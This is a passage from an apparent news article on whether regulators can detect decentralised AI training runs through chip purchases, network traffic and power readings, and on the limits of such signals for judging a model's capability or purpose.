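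Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, even across several sites. Governments could track their chip purchases, and the construction needed to lay fibre-optic cables between the sites would be hard to miss. Kryś and colleagues agree that training with less communication doesn't reduce the number of chips needed.

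The argument is convincing for training that needs constant, heavy exchanges of data, but weaker for reinforcement learning, where separate machines can generate most of the answers. Transformer notes that this could remove the need for very large sites or new cables. This approach would still produce traffic. Each contributor to INTELLECT-2 had to download tens of gigabytes for every new version of the model, and all of them fetched it from the same run.

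### Abilities and aims

Traffic and power readings can show that a system is active, roughly how large it is and where its machines are, but they reveal very little about how capable the model is. The decentralised model Consilience has four times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, so with the same training method its nodes would have exchanged four times as much data per synchronisation. Yet Consilience scored lower on the MMLU exam.

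A model's purpose is even harder to infer. Two training runs with the same number of parameters, tokens and chips would look almost identical from outside, even if one model learned from medical journals and the other from malicious software. Traffic to and from a finished model can show how many people use it, but not whether it gives them safe advice or follows its developer's instructions.

Even the most intrusive proposals don't try to infer such things from power readings. Baker and colleagues propose monitoring to establish which models, data and code a developer has used, so that inspectors can test the model itself.
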